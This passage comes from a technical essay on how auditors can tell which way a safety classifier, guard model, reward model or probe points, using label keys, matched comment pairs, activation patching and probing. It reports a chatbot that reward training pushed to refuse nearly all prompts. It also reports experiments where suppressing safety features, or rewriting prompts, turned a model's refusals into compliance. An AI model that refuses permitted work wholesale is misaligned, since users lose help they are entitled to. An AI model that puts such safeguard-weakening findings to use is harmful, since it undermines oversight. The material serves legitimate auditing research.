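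The wrapper can reverse the direction again. NVIDIA's documentation also describes a function that returns True when a message is allowed, so the model's "yes, block it" becomes False. The next line of code refuses the message if the result is not True. An auditor who saw only the model's answer or only the function's result could easily get the polarity wrong.

Other guard models use less transparent labels. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard chooses among short codes listed in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), where "ac" stands for abusive curses, "cy" for cyberbullying and "sec" for safe. Someone without the list might take "sec" for a security problem. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), YuFeng-XGuard makes its initial decision with the first token it writes and can explain it afterwards if asked. In the prompt for NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which *DynaGuard* (2025) reproduces, harassment is category S10.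 *SafePyramid* (2026) includes one prompt that calls for PASS or FAIL and another, for ShieldLM-14B, that allows "controversial" as a third answer.

Developers can also move the boundary between safe and unsafe text without changing which side is unsafe. *ExpGuard* describes two versions of Aegis-Guard, both fine-tuned on the same dataset. The Defensive version counts borderline texts marked "needs caution" as unsafe, and the Permissive version counts them as safe. The two versions have the same polarity but could classify a mildly rude comment differently.

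Some guard models let the customer define the property to detect. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models trained to label content according to a policy supplied with each request, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that developers can change the policy at any time. *CourtGuard* (2026) ran the smaller model with detailed safety rules in one message and the text to judge in another. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents a wrapper that adds an instruction to end the reply with VIOLATION or SAFE.

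With a model that applies a policy written by the customer, a news site could prohibit harassment, while a site running a contest for the rudest limerick could classify polite entries as violations. The model might follow the second policy less reliably because it is so unusual, but both sites would use the same weights. OpenAI trains the model to apply policies, and the customer's text determines what it detects. An auditor would therefore need the policy in force on a given day to know what counted as a "violation" that day.

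*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) proposes a different design, in which the label is part of the input. The method hides parts of the text and has a model reconstruct them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The text then receives the label that led to the better reconstruction. The polarity depends on which reconstruction the program treats as evidence of harm, so the auditor needs the comparison code as well as the model.

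### One guard model used in both directions

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from the Qwen team at Alibaba. The team fine-tuned the generative version on about 1.19 million examples. Other Qwen models labelled much of this data by vote, and people labelled a small set to check them. The prompt contains the safety policy, and the possible answers are safe, controversial and unsafe. Users can count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

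The largest model has an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks when the better of its strict and loose modes is chosen separately for each benchmark. The best earlier model averages 87.0. With either mode used for all seven, the largest model averages about 86, slightly below the earlier model. Its F1 on Aegis is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, while on OpenAI's moderation data it is 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The benchmarks use different cutoffs for unsafe text, and no single threshold suits all of them.

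The report calls safe prompts "positive" and unsafe ones "negative". But F1 is usually computed for the class of interest, and Fang and colleagues compute it for the unsafe class on several of the same benchmarks. An auditor who found "positive" in Qwen's training data and assumed it meant the class to detect would get the direction backwards.

The team's account of how it found controversial examples has a more serious inconsistency. The team first reports that doubling the share of safe examples makes the model more permissive. It then describes training a "strict" model with extra safe examples and a "loose" one with extra unsafe examples, and says the strict model tends to answer "unsafe", which contradicts the first claim. The team may have swapped two words by mistake, but a reader can't tell from the text which mixture produced which model.

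Qwen also used the guard model to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns to produce those that earn a high reward. The reward was 1 if the guard labelled both the answer and the reasoning before it "safe", and 0 otherwise. This training used the guard to find safe text and produce more of it, whereas a content filter built on the guard would use the same weights and label words to find and remove unsafe text.

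The chatbot learned to refuse almost everything. In its mode without visible reasoning, its refusal rate on the test prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, while the share of its answers that a separate judge rated safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7%. With a second reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3% and 86.5% of answers were rated safe. An auditor who examined only the guard would find no sign that it had been used to train the chatbot.

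The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores a chatbot's answer token by token, so it has a different readout. It passes the final hidden features through a small extra layer and then computes probabilities for the three labels (safe, controversial and unsafe). Each row of the final weights corresponds to one label, so the auditor needs a list that matches rows to labels. Training also includes a loss for naming the kind of harm, such as violence or sexual content, but only for unsafe and controversial examples. Any difference this causes is tied to the harmful examples, whichever rows their labels occupy.

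To label individual tokens, the team had several language models continue an answer from each point. A token counted as the start of unsafe text if the generative guard classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial and another model classified the text so far as unsafe. The streaming guard was therefore trained on labels derived partly from the generative guard's output, much as Anthropic's monitor was trained on another classifier's scores. In nearly 86% of 813 test answers, the streaming guard first flagged a problem within the sentence that people had marked as its start.

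### Input and output classifiers

Many companies use one classifier to check the prompts sent to a chatbot and another to check its answers. Anthropic used this arrangement for its earlier classifiers, which were language models fine-tuned on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder science exam. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material, since larger versions generally made fewer of these mistakes.

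The newer system from Cunningham and colleagues replaces the input check with a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. They compare its 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. But they report a rate of 0.073% for their own implementation of the earlier design, so the improvement on similar traffic was probably smaller.

OpenAI reportedly uses a fast classifier to find text about biology before a slower one checks it for harm. A high score from the first classifier means that a text is about biology, and most such texts are harmless. An auditor given only that classifier would not find a distinction between harmful and harmless text in it. She needs a diagram of the whole system to know what each score means.

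A team that trains an input or output filter from scratch is in the same situation as Anna and Ben. The label-flip symmetry applies, so the auditor needs both the readout and any code that follows it.

### Reward models

A reward model gives each answer from a chatbot a single score, which developers use in reinforcement learning. The usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Under the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who studied paired comparisons in the 1950s, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

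P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward model's score. The training loss for a pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a polite answer scores 1.2 and an insulting one −0.8. The difference is 2.0, so the model gives the polite answer a 0.88 probability of being preferred. If the polite answer was the chosen one, the loss is 0.13. If we swap "chosen" and "rejected" throughout the data and reverse the sign of the score, the insulting answer scores 0.8 and the polite one −1.2. The difference is still 2.0 and the loss still 0.13. With r = w·h, the gradients at the hidden features are also unchanged, so the symmetry argument applies to pairs as it does to single labels. If a team accidentally swapped the two columns of its data, it could therefore get a reward model that scores insults higher but has normal hidden features.

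Unlike a classifier's scores, these scores have no meaningful zero. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, and adding 5 to every score leaves those unchanged, so the bias has no effect on the loss. An auditor therefore can't determine the polarity by checking whether insults score above or below zero, and has to compare the scores of answers to the same prompt instead.

She also needs the code that uses the score. Reinforcement learning normally raises the reward, but a programmer can reverse its sign or write the code to minimise it. In the Qwen team's second reward, a separate model's helpfulness score counts in full for an acceptable answer, but the total is capped at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe answer. If the helpfulness score had the wrong sign, these caps would still penalise unsafe answers, but training would make acceptable answers less helpful.

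| Kind of system | Where the direction is stored | What the auditor must be given |
|---|---|---|
| Linear activation monitor | signs of the monitor's weights and bias; nothing in the host | the monitor, the host and the layers it reads |
| Monitor with a weighted loss or a maximum | also the loss, or the rule for combining token scores | the same, plus the training code and the combining rule |
| Monitor built from selected features | the list of features and their scores | the list, the sparse autoencoder and the labelled samples |
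| Guard model with a fixed policy | fine-tuning answers, label words and the question in the prompt | the model, the exact prompt, a key to the labels and the wrapper |
| Guard model with a customer's policy | the customer's policy | the policy in force at the time, plus everything in the row above |
| Filter trained from scratch | sign of the readout | the complete network and the wrapper |
| Reward model trained on pairs | sign of the readout, and whether later training raises or lowers the score | the complete model, the order of the pairs and the reinforcement learning code |

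## Testing which way the output runs

An auditor who can run the classifier can find its polarity with a handful of comments. She writes pairs of comments that differ only in whether they are harassment, scores both, and counts how often the harassing one scores higher. She could pair "You are pathetic, stop writing here" with "You are brilliant, keep writing here". Only the order of the two scores matters, so she doesn't need the threshold, the training data or the hidden features.

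Suppose the classifier ranks 90% of such pairs correctly. If a high score means harassment, the harassing comment has a 0.9 chance of scoring higher in each pair. If a high score means acceptable text, the chance is 0.1. Now suppose the harassing comment scores higher in 9 of 10 pairs. The odds in favour of "high means harassment" are

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.1⁹ × 0.9) = 9⁸ = 43,046,721

or about 43 million to 1. Each pair multiplies or divides the odds by 9, and the one exception cancels one of the nine successes. An auditor who had thought the opposite polarity a thousand times more likely would still end up at 43,000 to 1.

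These odds depend heavily on the assumed accuracy. The table gives them for a classifier that ranks 90% of pairs correctly, for one that ranks 60% correctly, and for one whose accuracy is unknown, in which case the auditor starts by treating every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. A value below 50% means the polarity is reversed.

| Pairs in which harassment scores higher | Odds at 90% accuracy | Odds at 60% accuracy | Odds with unknown accuracy |
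|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 58 to 1 | 2,047 to 1 |
| 9 of 10 | 43 million to 1 | 26 to 1 | 170 to 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 531,441 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 7 of 10 | 6,561 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 5 of 10 | even | even | even |

The right-hand column probably gives the most realistic odds for a classifier she has never seen before. More pairs are easy to write, though, and if she writes ten more and the total comes to 18 of 20, the odds in that column rise to about 9,000 to 1.

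The test shows her only the polarity. Versions B, C and D in the first table would all score the harassing comment lower in most pairs, despite their different training and uses. Writing more pairs can't show her how the labels were coded, because a reversed readout leaves no trace in the weights.

### Writing the pairs

Researchers who test hate speech filters have already written many suitable pairs. *HateCheck* (2020) contains 29 kinds of test, 18 with hateful texts and 11 with harmless ones. Each harmless text differs as little as possible from a hateful one, as in "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants".

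That pair still changes the most hostile word, so a filter that only counted hostile words would pass. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) includes harder contrasts, such as harmless swearing, negated hate, replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it, and attacks on objects. For the news site, the auditor could compare "You are garbage" with "That chair is garbage".

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose training data follow the same idea. For every category of harmful prompt, the developers wrote harmless counterparts that keep the topic and as much of the alarming vocabulary as possible, changing only the intent. They did this to stop the model from relying on keywords, but an auditor can use the same rules to write a test.

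Closely matched pairs are harder to classify, so she shouldn't assume 90% accuracy. *SafetyPairs* (2025) creates such pairs by editing unsafe pictures to change only what makes them unsafe. Models that read both images and text had more trouble classifying these pairs than pictures from an existing safety dataset.

The length of a text and the position of the decisive passage can also affect the output. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an experiment that varied where the passage appeared and how much harmless filler surrounded it. Several guard models became much less accurate when the passage came early in a long text. When the experimenters revealed prompts to such models a tenth at a time, the unsafe score often jumped as soon as an alarming fragment appeared. If the harassing comment in each pair is a single line and its counterpart is a paragraph, the auditor may be measuring the effect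 of length.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten pairs of the form "You are X" and "You are Y" may all succeed or fail for the same reason, and would then give little more evidence than one pair.

### A score that tracks something else

The odds in the table compare only two possibilities, that a high score means harassment and that it means acceptable text. The score might instead measure some other property. If that property ordered each pair at random, a result of 9 of 10 would favour a 90% accurate harassment score over random ordering by only about 40 to 1. A property that lines up with harassment in every pair is a bigger problem, because the result can then be 10 of 10 even though the score doesn't measure harassment.

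In a 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into two classes, X and Y. One class contained only Spanish code and the other only English prose, so the model could learn the task from either the language or the type of text. The researchers then gave it Spanish prose and English code, combinations absent from the fine-tuning data, and it sorted them by language.

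The researchers repeated this for 37 properties, including tone, lying and harmful advice. They built 663 pairs of properties and ran each pair in both arrangements, for a total of 1,326 contests. For code and language, the other arrangement is English code against Spanish prose. Both classes drew on the same list of topics, and the test passages were similar in length.

The outcomes were regular enough for the researchers to give each property a single score for its strength. Using scores estimated from the other pairs, they predicted the winner of a held-out pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes. Language was among the strongest properties, while lying, harmfulness and flattery of the user were among the weakest. In one contest, the researchers trained a classifier to separate emotional, false passages from flat, true ones. It then put a flat passage in which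 every sentence was false into the flat, true class, at odds of about 270 to 1.

In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, harmfulness competed better. Stating in the prompt which property to use usually helped fine-tuned models but barely affected the probes. Adding one of the missing combinations to the training data fixed the fourth combination in 69% of cases. The exact figures deserve some caution because AI tools did much of the coding and the write-up gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct.

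Suppose the news site's harassing training comments were mostly in Spanish and its acceptable ones mostly in English. The auditor can check for this by scoring all four combinations. These are invented scores, before the logistic function:

| | Harassing | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| English | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Harassment scores higher every time if she pairs Spanish insults with English compliments, and lower every time if she pairs English insults with Spanish compliments. In the second case, she would get odds of 3.5 billion to 1 for the wrong polarity from the 90% column. Within either language, harassment raises the score by only 0.6 or 0.8, while switching from English to Spanish raises it by more than 7. This classifier has the expected polarity for harassment, but it mainly detects Spanish.

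*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a dedicated classifier trained on biographies of male professors, coded 0, and female nurses, coded 1. On a balanced test set that also included female professors and male nurses, the classifier's output matched the profession 61.9% of the time and the gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it got the profession right for about 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses. An auditor who compared male nurses with female professors would probably conclude that a high score meant "professor".

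### Finding a negation in the wrapper

If an undocumented line in the wrapper replaces the score with one minus the score, the auditor can detect it by running the same pairs at the network's output and at the value the wrapper passes on. She will get 9 of 10 at the first point and 1 of 10 at the second. If two lines do this, the results at those two points will match, and she will notice only if she also tests the score between the two lines.

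She should trace each pair of comments through to the action the site takes. On a live site, she may see only whether the site blocked or published each comment. In many pairs it will treat both comments alike, which gives no evidence about polarity, so she counts only the pairs in which it published exactly one.

### Changing a feature and recording the score

An auditor with access to the inside of the network can change one hidden feature, let the remaining layers run as usual, and record whether the score rises or falls. Ablation sets the feature to zero or a neutral value, steering adds to it, and activation patching replaces it with the value it had when the network processed a different text.

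In both Anna's and Ben's networks, a harassing comment has hidden features (2, 1). It scores 1.1 with Anna's readout (0.8, −0.5) and −1.1 with Ben's, which has the signs reversed. Setting the first feature to zero lowers Anna's score by 1.6, to −0.5, and raises Ben's by 1.6, to 0.5. Since the hidden features are identical, the opposite effects come from the readouts. If the auditor knows that the first feature responds to insults, she can conclude that a high score means harassment in Anna's network and acceptable text in Ben's.

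The sign of a feature's effect is easy to misread when activations can be negative. For the comment in the first section, the third hidden feature had an activation of −1.0 and a weight of −0.5. Setting the activation to zero lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.5, so the feature seems to raise the score, even though increasing it lowers the score. It is safer to record how much the score changes per unit increase in the feature.

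In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse autoencoder features. The features are never negative, so the sign of each weight shows, without any experiment, whether the feature raises or lowers the reward. A feature that a language model described as derogatory and offensive has a weight of −0.000828, so offensive language lowers the reward. A feature for ethical considerations has a weight of +0.000706. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, the rewards for good answers to safety-related prompts went up and the other rewards hardly changed.

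In most networks, the feature of interest lies several layers before the output, so the auditor has to run the experiment or estimate its result with an attribution method, which takes less computation. To run it, she must first decide what to put in the feature's place. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares several options and notes that zero is the simplest but is usually a value that never occurred in training. Suppose a feature with a readout weight of 1 is 5 on insults and 4 on polite comments. Setting it to zero lowers an insult's score by 5 and a polite comment's by 4. Replacing it with its average, 4.5, lowers the insult's score by 0.5 and raises the polite comment's by 0.5, so the changes reflect only the difference between the two. The paper also describes language models in which later layers partly make up for the removal of an earlier one, so a small effect is weak evidence that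 a network doesn't use a feature.

Activation patching avoids artificial values and needs only the matched pairs. Suppose an insult scores 2.0 and its polite counterpart scores −1.5, a gap of 3.5. The auditor runs the insult again but gives one feature the value it had for the polite comment. If the score falls to 0.6, that feature accounts for 1.4 of the 3.5, or 40%. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, measures patches on the same scale for pairs of preferred and rejected answers, where 1.0 means that the patch removes the whole preference.

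She can also patch the insult's value into the run on the polite comment, but this tests something different. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), spoiling a good run tests whether a component was necessary for the behaviour, and repairing a spoiled run tests whether it was sufficient. The paper also recommends measuring scores before the logistic function, because probabilities exaggerate changes near the threshold. When a score falls from 0 to −2, the probability drops from 0.50 to 0.12, but when it falls from 6 to 4, the probability drops only from 0.998 to 0.982. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and the method of spoiling the run could change which parts of a model seemed to matter.

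In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), steering a language model by adding to a feature changed its output in predictable ways, but how well this worked depended on the layer and the amount added. An auditor should therefore try several amounts and check that the sign of the effect stays the same.

These experiments can also expose a classifier that has learned the wrong property. In the biography classifier, the researchers found 67 features that influenced the output and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. After they set those 55 to zero, which didn't require any biographies of male nurses or female professors, the output matched the profession 88.5% of the time and the gender 54.0%, close to chance. The test is now a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and *Aligned Training* (2026) uses it to compare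 ways of training them. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with seven guard models that had learned a cue associated with the "unharmful" label. By suppressing a few internal components, they cut the average rate of errors this cue caused from 16.39% to 3.44%.

### Features that other features suppress

Most features in a sparse autoencoder are zero for any given text, and setting those features to zero has no effect. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, argue that some of these inactive features matter. They study language models that refuse harmful requests, so the output they measure is a refusal or an answer instead of a dedicated classifier's score.

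They use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but rewrite the computation inside a layer. About 99% of a transcoder's features are inactive on any one prompt. Some are inactive because nothing in the prompt activates them. Others would be active if different features didn't hold them down, and Swain and Dutta call these suppressed. They rank features by a measure called the counterfactual activation potential:

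CAP = z(drive) × z(suppression) × criticality

The drive is how strongly the prompt pushes the feature towards activity, and the suppression is how much other active features inhibit it in total. The z means that both are measured in standard deviations from the average of the features under study. Criticality is the share of refused prompts that the model answers when the researchers set the feature to zero. One feature of Qwen3-8B scored 1.42 for drive, 1.20 for suppression and 0.499 for criticality, which gives a CAP of 0.85.

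CAP can be high when two of its three parts are negative, because two negative numbers have a positive product, so the paper is not quite right that CAP is high only when all three parts are high. The second-highest CAP value for Llama-3.2-1B belongs to a feature with z values of −0.485 and −2.606, which is driven and suppressed less than the average feature. The criticality figures don't have this problem and are more useful for an auditor.

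To measure criticality, Swain and Dutta ran five models on 86,157 prompts and picked 50 features in each that were more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones. They set each feature to zero on refused prompts where it was active and had another language model judge the new answers. The highest criticality for a single feature ranged from 53.8% in Qwen3-8B to 82.5% in Gemma-3-4B-IT. They counted a feature as validated if removing it reversed even one refusal, and 78% to 100% of the candidates passed. This standard is easy to meet, since interfering with random features reversed 5% of refusals in a related test.

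That related test made the features that suppress the safety features eight times as active, without changing the safety features directly. The safety features' activations fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals turned into compliance. Doing the same to random features from the same layers lowered the safety features' activations by 6%.

The reverse experiment mostly failed. The researchers took 182 rewritten prompts that had got Gemma-2-2B to comply with requests it had previously refused, and restored one safety feature at a time to its original activation. The model went back to refusing in only 27 cases (14.8%), with rates for individual features between 0% and 30%. Three of the ten features had an average activation of zero on the original prompts, so restoring them may have tested little. Still, the overall result fits the distinction between necessary and sufficient components.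 Refusal seems to depend on several features, so removing one can end it, but restoring one rarely brings it back. An auditor could therefore find that removing a feature lowers the harassment score while adding it elsewhere does little, without the two results contradicting each other.

Inferring a feature's sign from geometry, without running these experiments, can give the wrong answer. Each feature adds a vector to the model's activations, and Swain and Dutta also compared those vectors with the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which other researchers have linked to refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, the candidates' vectors leaned very slightly towards refusal, with an average cosine of 0.033 (1 would mean perfect alignment and 0 a right angle). In Qwen3-8B, the vectors of the features with the highest CAP leaned away from refusal. Setting safety features to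 zero turned refusals into compliance in both models, so the vectors alone would have given the wrong sign for Qwen3-8B.

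## Probing the hidden features

Changing features one at a time is slow, and a network often spreads a distinction over many of them. A probe is a small classifier that combines many features into one score. The auditor trains it on the hidden features of the network she is examining, using her own labels, and its accuracy measures how well those features separate harassing comments from acceptable ones. The probe can't show which of the two the developers trained the network to detect, because her labels determine which one gets a high score.

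### Fitting a probe

A researcher first collects comments and labels harassment as 1 and acceptable text as 0. She runs each comment through the network, keeping its weights fixed, and saves the hidden features as a list of numbers. She then fits the probe to predict the labels from most of these lists and measures its accuracy on the rest. Logistic regression is a common choice for probes, including monitors, which are probes deployed as classifiers.

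An even simpler probe subtracts the average of one class from the average of the other. Suppose two insults have hidden features (2, 1) and (3, 0), and two polite comments have (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The averages are (2.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Their difference is (3, 0) and their midpoint is (1, 0.5). A comment's score is 3 × (first feature − 1), which gives the insults 3 and 6 and the polite comments −3 and −6. If the auditor had coded polite comments as 1, she would have subtracted in the opposite order and got (−3, 0). Every score would change sign, and the probe would still classify all four comments correctly.

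Reversing the output of a probe that detects harassment with 95% accuracy therefore always gives a probe that detects acceptable text with 95% accuracy. Training a probe on Anna's network would also produce the same probe as training it on Ben's, since their hidden features are identical.

To get a sign from the network itself, she has to compare the probe with the readout. The cosine between the probe, (3, 0), and Anna's readout, (0.8, −0.5), is 0.85, and with Ben's readout it is −0.85. She can read the polarity of the output from this, but she could have found it without a probe by testing ten pairs of comments.

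### Control tasks

A probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred comments to learn from may also reach high accuracy by memorising which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to check for this. In a control task, the experimenter gives each word a random label and keeps that label throughout the data. The network can't have learned these labels in its own training, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

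The auditor could assign each opening word a random label by coin toss, so that, for example, every comment beginning with "You" is labeled 1 and every comment beginning with "This" is labeled 0. Suppose a linear probe is 90% accurate on harassment and 58% on the random labels, while a larger probe is 92% and 85% accurate. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 32 points for the linear probe and 7 for the larger one, so the linear probe is better evidence that the hidden features separate harassment from other text. Reversing all her labels would not change either selectivity.

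### Properties that a network encodes but doesn't need

A control task checks the probe, but even a very selective probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied this question with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They probed for the tense of the main verb and for whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

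For each property, they trained some networks on data in which it never varied. In the tense version, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They compared these networks with others trained on equally large samples of the ordinary data. They also made sure that no word that reveals a property appeared in both the probe's training data and its test data, so memorising words wouldn't help. The table gives the tense probe's accuracy for two of their four designs. Guessing would give 50%.

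| Network | Starting word vectors | Trained on mixed tenses | Trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the word vectors | pretrained | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Reads the sentence in both directions | pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Adds up the word vectors | random | 61.3% | 61.4% |
| Reads the sentence in both directions | random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Across all four designs and all three properties, removing the need for a property never lowered the probe's accuracy by as much as 3 points. Most of what the probe could read came from the pretrained word vectors, which other people had trained for a different purpose. An auditor whose classifier started as a public language model should therefore run the same probe on the original model. If the accuracy is just as high there, she can't attribute the separation to the harassment training.

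Ravichander and colleagues also created a task in which the property was pure noise. The network had to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and they inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units kept less of this useless information, but a larger probe didn't necessarily extract more of it.

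Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, had already found the same thing with more sensitive properties. They trained a network to classify faces as male or female, which it did with 90.4% accuracy, and then probed its last hidden layer for race, which was almost unrelated to gender in their data. The probe was right 62.2% of the time, against 42.5% for always guessing the largest group. When they trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race, a probe could still tell four races apart with 61% to 62% accuracy. They also trained a network to estimate the age of a tweet's author. A probe of its hidden features identified the author, out of 151 people, 38.5% of the time, against 6.9% for always guessing the most frequent author.

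They also tried to remove the unwanted property by training the network against a second network that learned to predict it. The race probe's accuracy fell to 53.3%, but rose to 59.4% after they learned a transformation that partly undid the removal. On the tweets, the removal cut accuracy from 76.2% to 58.0% for age, but only from 38.5% to 34.3% for authorship.

Given these results, a successful probe is weak evidence of what a network was trained to do. A face classifier can encode race even when its task has nothing to do with race, and a topic classifier for news comments could well encode harassment. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a failed probe can be more informative, though the recovery of race in the face classifier suggests trying several probes before concluding that the information is gone.

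Later results on other networks agree. In the biography classifier from the previous section, the output mostly followed gender, although the hidden features also encoded profession. An auditor needs interventions like the ones in that section to find out whether a network uses the information a probe can read.

Song and Shmatikov put new final layers on their trained networks and retrained them on small datasets to predict the sensitive property instead. On six of seven datasets, the reused networks always beat networks trained from scratch on the same data, by up to 15 points. The researchers conclude that regulators may be able to control how people apply a model, but can hardly treat what it has learned as a declared purpose.

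### Contrast-Consistent Search

The auditor's labels supply the sign. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels, is the clearest case of finding an axis but not its sign. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to read from a language model's hidden features whether a statement is true, including when people don't know the answer and so can't label the training data.

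CCS turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237? No". One of them must be true and the other false. The program records the model's hidden features for both. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. A linear probe with a logistic function converts what remains into two numbers between 0 and 1: p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the average of

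L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is low.

If a probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 and the confidence loss is 0.1² = 0.01. A probe that gives p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.9 has the same losses, even though its answer is "no" instead of "yes". Reversing the signs of a probe's weights and bias changes every probability p to 1 − p, so any probe whose p⁺ and p⁻ always add up to 1 has the same loss as its reverse.

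The equality is not exact when the probabilities are inconsistent. The last column of this table uses a symmetric confidence loss that Farquhar and others proposed in 2023. This loss squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Total with the symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
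| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third and fourth rows are each other's reverse, but their original losses are 0.05 and 0.02. This difference doesn't help find the sign, because the original loss is lower for whichever row has probabilities that add up to less than 1, regardless of which text is true. The symmetric loss is the same for both rows.

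Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They trained each probe from ten random starts and kept the one with the lowest loss. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after calibration to split their answers evenly. Logistic regression trained on the same features with labels reached 83.7%. These averages exclude one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Probes trained on one dataset often worked about as well on others, so the method was probably not just picking up quirks of each dataset.

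To measure accuracy, they had to decide which end of the axis meant "yes". They computed the accuracy both ways for each test set and reported the higher one, so a probe that got 28.8% of a test set right would have counted as 71.2% accurate. If they had chosen the sign by coin toss, the expected accuracy would have been exactly 50%, however good the axis was.

Choosing the better of two labellings also raises the baseline. On a test set of 400 statements, guessing averages about 52% under this rule. Probes with random weights can do far better, because all the statements on one side of an axis get the same answer. A researcher who reran the method on two of the models found that these untrained probes averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets. CCS did clearly better than that, but comparing it with 50% overstates how well it did.

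In another experiment, a language model's hidden features were more reliable than its answers. When Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have affected the model more than the falsehoods did. Under either explanation, a probe could read information from the hidden features that didn't reach the output.

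### Which axis CCS finds

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, late 2025) re-examines CCS and helps to explain why it works on some datasets and fails on others. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on nine datasets, with 30 random starts each, using the symmetric confidence loss and hidden features from one layer of Llama-2-7b. When they probed at the answer, accuracy averaged 99% or 100% on three sets of simple facts. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points, and on two other datasets it was below 60%.

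They then trained probes with each of the two loss terms alone on the five datasets where CCS had worked well. With the confidence loss alone, average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. With the consistency loss alone, it fell to between 60% and 70%. This drop is surprising if the confidence loss only exists to stop the probe from answering 0.5 every time. When they prevented that by other means, accuracy with the consistency loss alone didn't recover.

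Their explanation is that the confidence loss steers the probe towards axes along which the hidden features vary a lot. Along an axis with hardly any variation, all the probabilities are close to 0.5, so the two probabilities for a pair add up to about 1 and the consistency loss is low whatever the texts mean. They argue that the important thing is whether the two texts of a pair lie on opposite sides, relative to how widely the texts spread along the axis.

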